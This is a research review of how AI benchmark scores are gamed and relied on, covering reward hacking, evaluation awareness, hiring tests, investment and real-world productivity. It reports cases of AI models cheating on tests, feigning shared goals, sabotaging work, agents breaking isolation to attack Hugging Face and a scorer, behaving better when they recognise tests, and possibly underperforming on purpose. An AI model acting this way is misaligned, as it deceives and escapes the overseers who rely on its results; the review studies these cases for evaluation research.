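*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on tests behaves normally otherwise. If it does, reward hacking is a problem only for scores. Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments where those methods worked.

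The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and sometimes tried to sabotage the work when acting as a coding agent. Standard safety training, based on ordinary conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

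The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while a model with permission learns only to cheat on those tasks. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training.

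This experiment shows that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads in normal training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments open to abuse. Giving a model permission to cheat also doesn't fix the benchmark, since the scores are just as inflated as they would be without permission.

Developers might instead use a second model to detect cheating and penalise it in training. METR warns that the detector then becomes part of the grader. Training discourages the cheating the detector catches but rewards any cheating it misses, so the detected rate can fall even if the model cheats as much as before. METR cites OpenAI's finding that training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR prefers to use a detector to find loopholes and then fix the scoring program.

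### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents went much further than exploiting a faulty test. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark in which each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Many agents had been assigned impossible tasks, because the weakness could not be used to retrieve the data.

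METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another then found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on the hosting site Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and written reasoning to work out why.

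The agents seemed to have attacked the scorer mainly to understand how it worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a general way to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. They didn't use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the false answers would probably have passed.

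Keeping a benchmark's answers secret would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack. The investigating team had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to search a very large number of records, and could not examine how training had produced this behaviour. The investigation provides no evidence on whether the behaviour came from earlier training on impossible tasks, where a model can score only by cheating.

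### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a test result is useful only if the model would behave much the same outside the test.

At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways whether a model could tell it was being tested, as reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They counted how often the model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. They also asked it directly, either by showing it two records of work and asking which was more likely to come from a test, or by asking at the end of a task whether the task had been a test.

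The tests placed each model in a simulated AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without a separate reasoning step and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. The researchers found no sabotage by either model, but a model may behave well because the situation looks like a test.

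Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks from their own institute through the simulation to find out how the models recognised the sabotage tests. The models could barely tell these simulated records from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better at recognising the sabotage tests, so the unusual task was probably a bigger clue than the simulation. Better simulation can't fully solve this problem, because models are seldom in a position to sabotage safety research in normal use, and any task that lets them do so will look suspicious.

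Training can make models mention being tested more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that being aware of a test caused models to take fewer hidden actions against their instructions. A model could therefore appear to become more honest during training because it was getting better at recognising tests.

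A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does in a share q of runs, and misbehaves at a rate m in the others. The test will then find misconduct at a rate of

observed rate = (1 − q) × m

If the observed rate is 1% and q is 20.6%, then m is about 1.3%, so the result is only slightly misleading. If q is 95%, m is 20%. If q were 100%, the observed rate would be zero however large m was. Nobody observes q directly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one and act no differently.

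METR notes that its tests of ability probably look more like the environments in which models train for high scores than like ordinary user requests. If so, models may cheat more in these tests than in normal use, while tests of misconduct like those at the AI Security Institute may find too little of it. Recognising a benchmark can also help a model find its answers. Prasad and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which a model found a benchmark's encrypted answer set.

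### Could AI improve itself against benchmarks?

Several AI companies hope to automate AI research, so that each model helps build a better one. If these systems measured their progress by benchmarks, all the problems above would affect them too. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI improving itself in isolation would therefore make score gains that don't carry over to the outside world.

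He argues that models become good at what they practise, which is why companies build so many separate training environments. For most kinds of work, he says, companies have plenty of text about the work but no record of people doing it, like having chess commentary but no games to train a chess program on. He also argues that simulation can't supply the missing practice, because some information, such as which product customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. A model trained in a data centre could raise its score on a test of political skill without its developers finding out whether it could win an election.

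The evidence for the first step is mixed. Small models trained in one environment improved little in others, as Reed would expect, but larger models trained on varied tasks improved noticeably on tasks outside their training.

He also relies on a finding that people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. This shows that scores are too high, but a rising score could still reflect real improvement. If maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions whatever the score, a model whose score doubled would also produce twice as many usable solutions. His conclusion holds only if the share of passing solutions that maintainers would accept falls as scores rise.

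Some important kinds of work have checks that don't depend on a benchmark's fixed questions. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof, and a researcher can time a piece of software or test a language model's predictions on text written after its training. An isolated system could keep producing new problems of these kinds, get reliable feedback, and use the problems to find better ways of learning. Researchers could check that a new learning method worked generally by developing it on some fields and testing it on others they had kept aside.

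Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory would have a diverse enough set of problems to judge a learning method. Setting aside whole fields for testing would partly address this doubt, but only in fields where the laboratory already has reliable data. Even checks that seem objective need protection against cheating. Speed is among the easiest things to measure, yet one of o3's cheats in METR's tests made a program seem to run almost infinitely fast.

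The argument is therefore strongest where only events outside the laboratory can show whether an answer was good. One of his examples is choosing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. An isolated system might make real progress in mathematics and write much faster software but still be unable to tell whether its drone designs had improved.

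## How do scores decide who gets money, jobs and contracts?

Most people who make decisions about AI systems can't test them properly. A hospital choosing a model, or an investor assessing a start-up, would need specialists and weeks of trials to find out what a system can do. A published benchmark score is free and puts every system on the same scale. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) gives similar reasons for the spread of benchmarks within research. With one agreed number, researchers can compare contributions quickly, without waiting for peer review or for a theory of why a method works.

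There is good evidence that benchmark scores shape research, and one company has described in detail how it used them to hire people. The evidence that scores influence investment and purchasing consists mostly of unsupported claims.

### Treating the measure as the thing itself

It is reasonable to use a score when nothing better is available, as long as people remember that it is a proxy, but they often forget. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term *surrogation* for managers' habit of acting as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might track a survey score, and its managers might come to think that the score is customer satisfaction.

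In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. Their explanation, drawn from psychology, is that people faced with a hard question ("are our customers satisfied?") often answer an easier one ("did the survey score go up?") without noticing. Surrogation also differs from chasing a bonus, because it persisted after the bonus was gone and even when favouring the measure cost people money.

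In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and choose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine met the official standard, but they could still make the water worse, which might harm people in poor health. Half the participants received a fixed $5 for the decision, and the other half a share of the money they saved. Akinyele used the number of the chosen option, from 1 to 9, as the measure of surrogation. It averaged 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the share of savings. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

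This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants with a share of the savings earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment and may have known that the water would suffer. *Surrogation* avoids that problem. It found that managers surrogated when a measure was simply present, with no pay attached, and that doing so took less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim separate.

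None of these experiments involved AI, but if the results carry over, even an investor with nothing to gain from a benchmark could read "80% on SWE-bench" as "does 80% of a programmer's work". A developer who games the same benchmark may not make this mistake. The multiple-measure result also suggests that publishing a single combined score is risky, because it hides disagreements between tests that might remind readers what each test leaves out. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy. People who choose an AI system from a leaderboard have usually had no part in deciding what the leaderboard measures.

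### Publishing research

A record score helps researchers publish. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the case for a new method now depends largely on beating the previous best on a relevant benchmark. The most famous reward for doing so came in 2024, when John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for models that predict protein structure. Their models had far outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a prediction challenge that began in 1994.

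Koch and colleagues cite a complaint from people in the field that researchers need record results on established benchmarks to get published, and that this holds back new ideas. Comparing how often reviewers accept similar papers with and without record results would test this better than testimony does.

Koch and colleagues did count which datasets researchers use. In June 2021 they downloaded Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine learning papers to datasets and results. They then studied 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as face recognition, and measured how unevenly each area used its datasets. For this they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

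Gini = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use)

A coefficient of 0 means that researchers use every dataset equally often, and 1 means that they all use the same one. Suppose researchers in an area have used its five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times. The average difference in use between two datasets is 24 and the average use is 20, so the coefficient is 24 / (2 × 20), or 0.60. The median across research areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, with a smaller rise in language research.

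Twelve institutions supplied the datasets in more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses by researchers for which Koch and colleagues could identify the dataset's home institution.

Two other studies found similar concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5%. *DataFinder* (2023) found that, among papers using at least one public dataset, more than half in every field used one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of driving data. The 2022 study drew on the same catalogue as Koch and colleagues, so its findings are only partly independent of theirs.

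Researchers also use popular datasets for tasks those datasets weren't designed for. In the median research area, about 58% of dataset use involved datasets made for a different task, even though most of the individual datasets used there were made for the area's own task. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers tested on datasets developed for that purpose. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers gain credibility by competing on a famous dataset, even when a more specific one would suit the problem better.

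They also acknowledge innocent reasons for this. Researchers can't compare methods unless they use the same test, and some data, such as medical records, is expensive or available to only a few institutions. The figures are therefore consistent with the complaint about publishing but don't prove it. They do show that a fault in one popular test can affect a large share of a field's results.

### From papers to jobs

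The link between record results and jobs is mostly an inference. Research employers look at publications, so if record results help people publish, they probably also help them get hired. A high place in a Kaggle competition can help a job applicant too, although luck often decides the order near the top.

Raising benchmark scores may also be part of some jobs at AI companies. Ilya Sutskever has suggested that researchers choose training tasks with release-day results in mind, but he offered no data.

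### Do investors pay for scores?

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, writes that investors use benchmark scores to justify valuations, but he gives no example. Reiter argues more specifically, though without figures, that AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing because they have noticed that their valuations go up when they report good scores and don't go down when academics question them.

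If he is right, developers have little reason to be careful. Suppose an inflated score adds $10 million to what investors will pay for a company, and there is a 30% chance that somebody exposes it. If exposure would cost the company $40 million, the expected loss is $12 million, which is more than the gain. If exposure costs nothing, the company gains $10 million however likely it is to be caught. Better detection would then deter nobody until investors or customers started to penalise companies for inflating scores.

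But the two halves of Reiter's claim need separate evidence. If a valuation doesn't fall when academics object, investors may believe the score anyway. Or they may never have relied on it, perhaps because they were looking at revenue, and in that case a good score wouldn't have raised the valuation either. Falls are also hard to see because most AI start-ups are private, and nobody reprices them until they next raise money or sell shares. By then their products and markets have changed too.

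The same difficulty affects cases where funding followed a score. The start-up Cognition announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 with a record result on SWE-bench, and soon afterwards raised money at a higher valuation. But the announcement also included product demonstrations, and investors at the time were eager to back almost any kind of AI. The score may have helped, but we can't tell how much from the order of events. Investors have also put money into the company behind Chatbot Arena, so ranking models has itself become a business. The developers it ranks are among its most obvious potential customers, which could make it harder for the company to enforce rules they dislike, such as limits on private testing.

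Corrected scores would provide a better test of whether investors rely on a benchmark. If they do, companies that lose the most points when someone repairs it should then raise money on worse terms than similar companies whose scores stay about the same. But corrections come late. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit of the benchmark 18 months later, in February 2026. Investors who had relied on the scores in the meantime could not take their money back.

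### A hiring test that models learned to pass

Employers have long used tests to choose people, and AI models can now take many of the same tests. In January 2026, Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* described how this affected a test Anthropic uses to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that AI models need.

Applicants had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip. Their score was the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic steps) the finished program took to run, so lower was better. Hume wanted the exercise to resemble real work, require no narrow expertise and be deep enough that even strong applicants wouldn't finish. Applicants could use AI tools, as they would on the job. More than 1,000 people completed the exercise over about two years, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

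The exercise seems to have worked well. One early applicant scored far above the rest of his group, and soon after joining he worked around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the company's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and the exercise let them show skill that wasn't evident from the little experience on their CVs. But Hume can't tell how many good engineers the exercise screened out, because an employer sees only how the people it hires perform.

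By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole exercise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume started a second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the time to two hours. That version lasted several months.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark on the test in under an hour. It then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out any further improvement. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and by the end of two hours it had matched the best human score for that time. The model had received a hint, though, and the person it matched had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model. A more rigorous run in Anthropic's own harness confirmed that Opus 4.5 could beat people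 within two hours.

These are some of the results that Hume reports:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

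With more time and better software, the same model cut its program's cycle count by 24%. The fastest program written by a person with no time limit was still much faster than anything Claude had produced by January 2026, so whether people or models did better depended on how much time they had.

Hume considered banning AI tools but did not want to, partly because engineers use them at work. He also rejected asking applicants to do much better than Claude could alone. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so an applicant trying to direct Claude would always be behind, and the best strategy might be to let it work alone.

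Hume tried a new problem instead, based on a difficult piece of his own work. Opus 4.5 solved it when it had more time to think. Many engineers have struggled with similar problems, and Hume suspects the model had learned from what they wrote. He then tried a set of puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language, modelled on a series of video games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tested, and his colleagues confirmed that people could beat the model on the others.

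The puzzles look much less like the job, which Hume had to accept so that the exercise could still tell applicants apart. He regrets this but thinks that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". In early results, applicants' scores correlate well with the quality of their past work.

The old exercise now serves as a test for models. Hume had been trying it on new models before their release, and Anthropic has published it as an open challenge. The company invites anyone who gets below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 came out, to send in their code and a CV.

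### Why a pass means less for a model

According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on hard debugging, designing systems and working out how to check that those systems are correct. He finds these skills difficult to test objectively in a short time. A two-hour hiring exercise is still useful because people who do well on it tend to have these skills too.

Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants could do the whole job. If 80% of them pass the exercise, along with 5% of the other applicants, then 16 capable people and 4 others pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that someone can do the job from 20% to 80%.

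Those percentages come from experience with people and don't apply to a model, which may have read thousands of solutions to similar problems and can write code far faster than any applicant. If such a model would pass 80% of the time whether or not it could do the rest of the job, the employer learns nothing about the rest from a pass. The pass does show that the model can speed up a program like this one, which is valuable in itself. To find out whether a model can debug a large system, a company needs to test it on that task.

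A low score can mislead in the same way. Hume kept the new puzzles because Opus 4.5 did badly on them, so its low scores there are poor evidence that people are better engineers in general.

### Buying a model by its rank

A customer who picks a model from a leaderboard similarly assumes that its test score predicts how well it will do the customer's task. Buntz writes that engineers use benchmark scores to decide which model to deploy, and Koch and colleagues say companies increasingly use benchmarks to judge whether an algorithm is ready for use. Neither account includes purchasing records, so it is unclear how often customers choose a product because of its score and how often they use the score only to make a shortlist.

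The consequences are clearest in face recognition, which police forces use. Koch and colleagues found that researchers in this area rely on a small number of datasets, many of which contain racial and gender biases. The creators of two of the most popular had recently withdrawn them, one over serious ethical violations. If a dataset has few dark-skinned faces, a police force could learn little from a high score on it about how often the system would misidentify dark-skinned people.

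Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a government buyer that chooses between weather forecasting models by their scores on WeatherBench, a benchmark of global forecasts. They argue that this is justified only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions people will make with the forecasts, a condition they call *consequential validity*. Suppose one model's temperature forecasts are off by 1.0 degree on average and another's by 1.2, but the first misses half of all severe storms and the second misses one in ten. The first would rank higher on a temperature benchmark, but a city that uses forecasts to plan evacuations should choose the second.

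A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that an AI agent can do the tasks being tested. Buntz reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit weaknesses in the software behind eight popular benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. Nobody has sold the agent, but a customer who saw only its scores would have had no reason to reject it.

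### When a high score brings extra duties

Scores can also affect how a model is regulated. The EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which brings additional obligations. Some AI companies have similar rules of their own that require stronger safeguards before release if a model shows dangerous abilities in testing.

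These rules reverse the usual incentive, because a developer who wants to avoid extra duties would prefer a low score. The developer could get one by testing the model with a poor harness or too little time, choices that can change a result considerably, as Hume's figures show. A model that recognises a test might also do worse on purpose, even if the developer didn't intend it.

Advertising provides some protection against companies understating their models' abilities, because a company can't easily tell customers that its model is the best at programming while telling a regulator that it is mediocre. But this protection covers only abilities that customers want. Companies have no commercial reason to publish high scores for helping someone make a weapon, so a regulator who relied on developers' own tests of such abilities would have little to compare the results with.

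### Did money arrive after the science?

Government funders were judging their grants by benchmarks before researchers made benchmarks their main way of judging one another's work. This history doesn't fit the common story that scientists built benchmarks to measure progress and money later corrupted them. The fact that money depends on scores therefore can't by itself explain why the scores have become less reliable.

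DARPA paid for both the research and the tests, so it knew what it wanted to learn and could order a new test if one was faulty. Most people who use benchmark scores today had no part in designing the tests, can't correct them, and may not know which harness produced a score.

More decisions also rest on the same score. Suppose a reviewer, an employer, an investor, a customer and a regulator each have a 20% chance of being misled about a system. If they check it independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 6%, and the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on one benchmark score that has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five are wrong is 20%. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the shared score misleads them, none of the five is left to notice the error.

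## Does progress on tests show up outside them?

Buyers, investors and regulators who rely on the same benchmark score need evidence from outside that test to find out whether it misled them. One option is a test written after a model's training ended, so the model can't have seen the answers. Another is a controlled trial, in which researchers give an AI system to one group of people but not another and compare how well the two groups do a job. Economists can also measure output in real work, such as how much software people release. Sometimes a system solves a previously unsolved problem, so it can't have copied a published answer.

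All of this evidence has limits. A new test usually has the same format as the old one, so it can reveal memorised answers but not practice at the format. Trials take months, and companies have often replaced the models by the time the results appear. Output in real work depends on customers, managers and many other things besides AI. A solved problem shows that a system can do something, but not how often it succeeds. The ImageNet retests were reassuring about rankings but covered only sorting photographs.

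### Scores that rise together

A language model that beats another on mathematics benchmarks usually beats it on coding benchmarks too. If developers raised scores only by preparing for each test separately, there would be less reason to expect this correlation. Epoch AI uses the correlation to combine scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

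The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that both have a difficulty of about 145. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

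A program estimates every C, D and α together from the table of published scores. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were never run on the same test, as long as scores from other models link the two sets of tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index fits the data reasonably well because the scores share a strong common factor. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained even more of the variation after they prepared all their models equally, so unequal preparation can't be the only source of the agreement between scores. This is good evidence that the scores track something more general than familiarity with individual tests.

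It is weaker evidence that this general thing is ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is

score = g + p + e

where g is ability that is useful everywhere, p is skill at being tested and e is whatever is peculiar to that test. If g and p are independent with a variance of 1 each, and e has a variance of 0.5, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.80. Half of what they share is still test-taking. Adding more benchmarks averages out e but leaves p untouched, and a model with a lot of practice at being tested would look generally capable.

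Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for some of the benchmarks in the index, which would make it overestimate their models. It mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Separating g from p requires results that don't come from a familiar test.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős still had 652 unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from these because he considered them the most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the original statement and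 not an easier one that resembles it.

AI systems had already solved some Erdős problems, but the evidence was hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who points out that companies announce successes and not failures. Ten solved problems are stronger evidence of ability if the company tried 20 than if it tried 2,000. Outsiders also rarely know how much a solution cost or how much a mathematician guided the search.

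The benchmark fixes those conditions in advance. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. It disproved one for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

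Epoch then gave Astra a larger budget and more attempts, under conditions that varied too much for the results to count as a benchmark score. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including the original two. It solved those two on every attempt, six at one and four at the other. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions. More money evidently helped with a few problems, but most stayed unsolved at every budget Epoch tried. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

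Five weeks after these results, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. By 29 October, the number of solved problems listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had grown to 17 out of 68, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release. Epoch lists OpenAI's solutions separately from its scores because OpenAI did not work within the benchmark's budget or harness.

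Experts have not reviewed all of this work. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that three manuscripts without Lean proofs have already been withdrawn. Even a proof that passes Lean can mislead readers about what it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, with the accompanying Lean code and found that the two did not match (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

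These results are still the strongest evidence that benchmark progress reflects some real ability, because a model can't have memorised the full solution to a problem nobody had solved. It might have combined known techniques in a new way, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, but mathematicians often do the same. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

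Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because most work has no grader as strict as a proof checker.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software repair is a more ordinary example. SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests, but a real project has maintainers, people who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that awaits review.)

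METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: the machine learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They could accept a patch or ask for changes, and they gave their main reason when they didn't accept it.

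Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, scores from the automatic grader averaged 24 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't properly fix the bug.

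Several features of the study could have shifted the result. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, because projects normally ask for them. But the models got only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. It also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, that assumption was wrong for one of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that tests that reject good patches may be more common.

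For Goodhart's law, it matters more whether the gap grew as models improved. METR estimates that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the gap may not have grown at all. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap seemed to shrink. The data establish that there is a gap but provide little evidence on whether it is widening.

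### What happens when people use the models?

People who use an AI system can correct its mistakes, so a trial with users might give better results than a test of the model alone. It might also give worse results if people don't know what to ask for or can't carry out the advice.

In a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. The series was completed by 5.2% of those with help from AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, about four people with AI and five without it completed the series.

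With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% margin on the difference is about 7.5 points either way, so AI help might have nearly doubled the success rate or reduced it almost to zero. The trial also used models from mid-2025. The result is evidence against the idea that a model with expert-level scores on biology questions will turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

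Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem with the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives. Every model did badly, which led some researchers to ask whether such events are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding they are requires ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or important facts that nobody had recorded. A disappointing trial of AI help needs the same caution as an impressive benchmark score.

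Studies of working programmers have found larger effects, but mostly in how much code people write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A study by He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while the share merged and the share later reversed stayed flat.

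He and colleagues' result seems to conflict with METR's, because if half of the patches that pass tests are unacceptable, doubling the number of pull requests should lower the share that projects merge. The programmers may have discarded or repaired bad patches before submitting them, which METR's models had no chance to do. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more code. Reviewers under pressure may also have become less strict. The reversal rate stayed flat, which is some evidence against that, but only for faults that people notice soon after the merge.

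In an earlier trial, in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks this is slightly less surprising given that some code passes the tests but isn't good enough for maintainers to merge, since developers have to spend time repairing it.

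### Why might scores run ahead of results?

There are at least four reasons why a high score might not lead to equally good results, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Models do worse on new questions of the same kind, and the gap grows as developers aim at the test |
| A test of the wrong ability | The gap was there before anyone aimed at the test, and new questions of the same kind don't remove it |
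| Slow adoption | Results improve as people learn to use a model, although the model stays the same |
| A bottleneck elsewhere | The step that AI helps with gets faster, but the whole job speeds up much less |

Only inflated scores are a Goodhart effect. A test that leaves out code quality was a poor measure of programming from the start, whether or not anyone tried to score well on it. Slow adoption and bottlenecks aren't flaws in the test, because results would lag behind the score even if it measured perfectly what the model can do.

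The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seems to exist mainly because SWE-bench measures the wrong ability. It never scored readability or adherence to a project's conventions, which many of the maintainers' objections were about. Models had seen some of the fixes, and the resulting score inflation may have contributed to the gap, but memorising a fix that a project had once merged should make a patch more acceptable to maintainers. A gap that clearly widened would be stronger evidence of a Goodhart effect, but METR's data can't establish whether it did.

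Several explanations could fit the laboratory trial. Biology benchmarks mostly test knowledge, but a novice also needs steady hands, good timing and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. The benchmarks may therefore not measure the abilities the trial required. The novices may also have used the models badly. Giving the same models to trained biologists, or giving novices several weeks of practice with them, would help to separate these explanations. A separate experiment could check for inflated scores by using new biology questions that were not in the models' training data.

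A bottleneck could account for the entire difference between coding activity and releases. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to the 180% increase. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

This equals 1.3, the observed increase in releases, if c is about 36%. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review each other's work and test the result, so a share of that size is plausible. But the calculation treats activity as speed and uses the highest estimate of the increase. Some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. The lack of extra downloads could mean that the additional software was poor or that people already had enough software.

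The same data can't show whether the benchmark scores were inflated, because a model with an accurate score and one whose score was 20 points too high could both produce this pattern. A small effect on the economy is therefore poor evidence that companies have been gaming tests, although critics of benchmarks often treat the two as one complaint.

### Do benchmarks define what they measure?

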